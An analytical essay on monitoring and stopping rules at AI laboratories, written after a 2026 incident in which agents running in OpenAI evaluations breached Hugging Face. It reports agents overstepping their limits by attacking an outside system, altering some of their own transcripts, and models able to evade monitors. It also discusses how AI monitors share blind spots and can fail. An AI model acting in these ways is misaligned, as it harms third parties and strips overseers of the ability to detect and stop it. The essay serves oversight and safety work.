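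In August OpenAI announced a larger monitoring system for its own research. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at each token it produces and pass anything suspicious to AI investigators. These examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the sequence of events, using more computing power at each stage. If they find a likely violation of an important security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Before the Hugging Face incident, it had concentrated monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, which did not include the evaluations that went wrong.

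OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring flags activity. Responders then have 30 minutes to show that a severe alert is false, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. A pause should therefore come within about an hour. That would have been fast enough in July, when staff had three days to stop the agents, but it is slow compared with how fast agents act. Anthropic's agents made more than a billion screened decisions in August, or over 1.3 million an hour.

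The more important change is that staff must justify continuing an evaluation after an alert. On June 27, the on-call staff let the evaluation continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have had to show that the alert was false, which it wasn't. But the rule applies only if the system rates the alert as severe, and staff could still call an alert false when it correctly reports behavior that they think is part of the test. OpenAI would need to define a false positive narrowly enough to exclude such alerts.

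People still decide whether to pause, but OpenAI's stated end goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues."

All these systems look for misconduct, so a well-behaved model that suddenly became much more capable would not trigger them. For capability jumps, a laboratory could use an interlock, a mechanism that blocks one step until another is complete. The software would lock every new checkpoint against wider use until the tests had run and the scores had fallen within the forecast range. If the test program crashed, the checkpoint would stay locked. The interlock would hold a surprising checkpoint automatically, without AI judgment and with few resources.

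### A test made in hindsight

OpenAI ran its current monitor on the records of the July incident and concluded that the monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. Henry (2026), in the blog post *Unread, Not Unreadable*, takes this as evidence that monitoring did not fail in July, since it wasn't running. That is a fair assessment of the monitor, and it puts the failure in the same class as the missing padlock at Buncefield.

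The result is still weak evidence of how well the monitor would work in another incident. OpenAI says that it improved the monitor's ability to catch the types of behavior in the incident "using the hindsight of our investigation", so the test covered behavior that the monitor had already been tuned to catch. The next group of agents may do something that nobody has tuned a monitor to detect.

A sufficiently sensitive monitor can also catch any incident, so the catch means little without the number of false pages at the same setting, which OpenAI's summary of its findings does not include. Suppose a laboratory monitors 100,000 runs a month and the monitor wrongly rates 0.1% of them as severe. Staff would get 100 false pages a month, or more than three a day, and would have to find the one real page among them. A page also does not guarantee that a run will be stopped. In June, staff received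 a correct alert and the run continued.

Finally, this is one incident. Even if OpenAI had never tuned the monitor on it, one success in one attempt would show with 95% confidence only that the monitor catches more than 5% of such incidents. As with the drills, showing a catch rate above 90% would take 29 successes in a row. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was more cautious about a monitor it had built to find cheating. It refined the monitor several times and checked it against examples people had found by hand, but still described the monitor's counts as lower bounds. OpenAI is similarly cautious about its own alignment tests. The change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

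A fairer test would make no further changes to the monitor, run it on incidents from another laboratory mixed into ordinary work, and count false alarms as well as incidents caught. The three laboratories that had such incidents in 2026 could exchange records to run this test.

### When a stop is worth its cost

A laboratory has to decide how likely a capability jump must be before it pauses. Let p be the probability that the jump is real, C the cost of a needless pause and H the harm from missing a real jump. Assume for now that a pause prevents all the harm. Continuing then has an expected cost of pH, and pausing has an expected cost of (1 − p)C. Pausing is cheaper when pH > (1 − p)C, which gives

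p > C / (C + H).

| H compared with C | Equal | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause if p exceeds | 50% | 9.1% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

If a missed jump is 100 times as bad as a needless pause, the laboratory should pause when the probability of a jump reaches about 1%. Roughly 99 out of 100 pauses at exactly that threshold would be needless. The rule would still be right, but it is hard to accept for the people whose work it interrupts.

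The probability depends on how common jumps are as well as on the alert. Take the earlier hypothetical test, which catches 90% of jumps but also goes off for 10% of ordinary checkpoints:

| Share of checkpoints with a real jump | 1 in 100 | 1 in 900 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that an alert is real | 8.3% | 1.0% | 0.09% |
| Decision at a threshold of 1% | Pause | Borderline | Continue |

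In the first column, an untested checkpoint has a 1% chance of containing a jump, which is already at the threshold before any alert. If a test raises no alert, the chance falls to about 0.1%. This is a good reason to use the interlock, which holds every checkpoint until it has been tested.

Commercial pressure changes the decision by changing how managers estimate C and H. Competitors gain during a pause, so managers may double their estimate of C. Much of the harm from a missed jump would fall on other people, so they may also count only a tenth of H. The ratio of H to C then falls from 100 to 5 and the threshold rises to 17%, so an alert with an 8.3% chance of being real no longer leads to a pause. Managers don't have to be reckless to reach this result. They may agree with the safety staff about the probability and disagree only about C and H, which is a reason to write the ratio down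 before the model exists.

The costs are only partly known. OpenAI reported that its pause and new safeguards were very costly and caused delays. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) cites experts who put the computing cost of investigating the July intrusion at $4 million to $15 million. If a short hold on one evaluation cost $50,000, a 0.5% chance of a $10 million harm would justify it, without counting damage to Hugging Face or to trust in OpenAI.

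Outsiders have questioned whether OpenAI paused soon enough. Four days after the company disclosed its part in the intrusion, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) reported that, according to experts, OpenAI's policy may already have required it to temporarily stop developing the models involved. By then OpenAI had stopped tool-using runs in its research clusters, but its two-week pause in training came later.

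A half-hour hold and a two-week pause should have different thresholds. If H is 10,000 times the loss from the hold, a 0.01% chance of a jump justifies the hold. If H is 20 times the loss from the pause, the chance must be nearly 5% to justify the pause. A program can therefore reasonably impose the hold by itself on weak evidence. People can use that half hour to find out whether the probability is high enough to justify the pause.

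The formula also has to account for late stops. If a late stop prevents only a tenth of the harm, H shrinks to a tenth of its value, and the threshold in the main example rises from 1% to 9%. The later stop therefore needs better evidence, and people who wait for more proof may never have enough to meet the rising threshold.

### The case against relying on AI monitors

The stopping rule needs a believable probability, and AI monitors increasingly supply the evidence for it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) notes that developers typically use one frontier AI agent to watch another. The two may share much of their training data, or even be copies of the same model, so they could miss the same things. The fuel storage guidance likewise says that a human check has no benefit if the checker uses the same wrong information as the person who made the mistake.

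Plant engineers allow for shared failures by estimating what fraction of a device's failures would affect all similar devices at once. Suppose each AI monitor misses 10% of serious cases, and 30% of those misses are common to all the monitors. Two monitors then miss 0.03 + 0.07² = 3.5% of cases, compared with 1% if they were independent. Three miss 3.0%, compared with 0.1% if they were independent. After the second monitor, a laboratory would gain more from adding a different kind of check than from adding another AI monitor.

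Staff may also trust the monitor too much. Participants in the complacency experiments did this with a machine that usually worked, and the British guidance warns that people who expect a checker to catch errors may take less care. A laboratory that adds a monitor and then cuts the hours people spend reading transcripts could have little more protection than before.

Monitors could also become less effective as the models they watch improve. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reports that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* concludes that Astra-class models could evade the company's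 monitors under adversarial conditions.

Monitors that read a model's written reasoning are especially vulnerable to failure. In *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, Brodsky (2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when this reasoning is the main clue that something is wrong. The transcripts may also be unreliable. Henry recounts that METR found agents in the July incident had altered small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and that METR could not rule out more skillful alterations it had missed.

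### What can be said for them

Much of this criticism compares AI monitors with a perfect monitor, but the usual alternative is no monitor, because people cannot read hundreds of millions of transcripts. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, acknowledge that reading a model's reasoning, like every other known method of oversight, lets some misbehavior through. They recommend using it alongside other methods.

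Models also misbehave less often than adversarial tests might suggest. OpenAI's findings about Astra came largely from tests in which the company told the model to evade monitoring, and its other evaluations found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. Jordan Taylor, a co-author of the December study, wrote in a personal assessment that overseers can, for now, usually catch AI systems that deliberately do bad things, but that they may be working under unusually easy conditions. This is a stronger reason to use the monitors today than to plan on depending on them in two years.

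Shared blind spots are easier to deal with if the layers use different evidence. OpenAI's detectors use internal activity as well as text, and an ordinary security tool finally exposed the agents in July by flagging unusual use of credentials. For capability jumps, the main stop can be a simple program that compares a test score with a limit. This program shares no training data with the model, and the model cannot change its result through persuasion. However, it depends on the model performing at its full ability on the test, so it also needs a second layer, such as people who use the model for real work.

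On balance, laboratories should use AI monitors widely but count on them for little protection. Until a monitor has passed tests it was not tuned on, a laboratory could start from the plant rule for alarms and assume that the monitor misses at least one serious case in ten and that a second monitor of the same kind adds almost nothing.

### Decisions that still need people

An automatic stop can only enforce limits that people have set. Those limits depend on C and H, which are judgments about how much harm is acceptable and to whom, and no test score can settle them. People whose deadlines don't depend on the run should set the limits before it begins.

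A program can hold a checkpoint because its score is six points too high, but a person still has to find out whether the model improved, cheated or benefited from a broken grader. This work takes 16 hours or more, and a stop makes it easier because nobody has to finish it before the harm begins. AI systems can do much of the searching, but if the suspect model or a closely related one writes the explanation, a person should check it against other evidence.

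The decision to restart needs the most care. Engineers often design a plant's automatic shutdowns so that the equipment stays off until an operator resets it. In July, OpenAI restarted its evaluations within three days of opening the incident, based on an incomplete diagnosis, and the agents were soon back online. The company now has clearer rules about who can approve a restart.

Two later restarts went more slowly. After agents in one of its tests acted against real people, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and said it would first tighten internet controls, add real-time monitoring and review how it designs evaluations. It resumed most of the work only after making these changes, less than two months after the pause, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company restarted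 its large reinforcement learning run on August 28, once new safety and security requirements were in place, but kept some smaller experimental runs on hold.

Both organizations made restarting depend on conditions that someone could check. A laboratory can go further by writing its conditions before any pause, since after a week's pause almost all of its staff will want to hear that the problem is solved.
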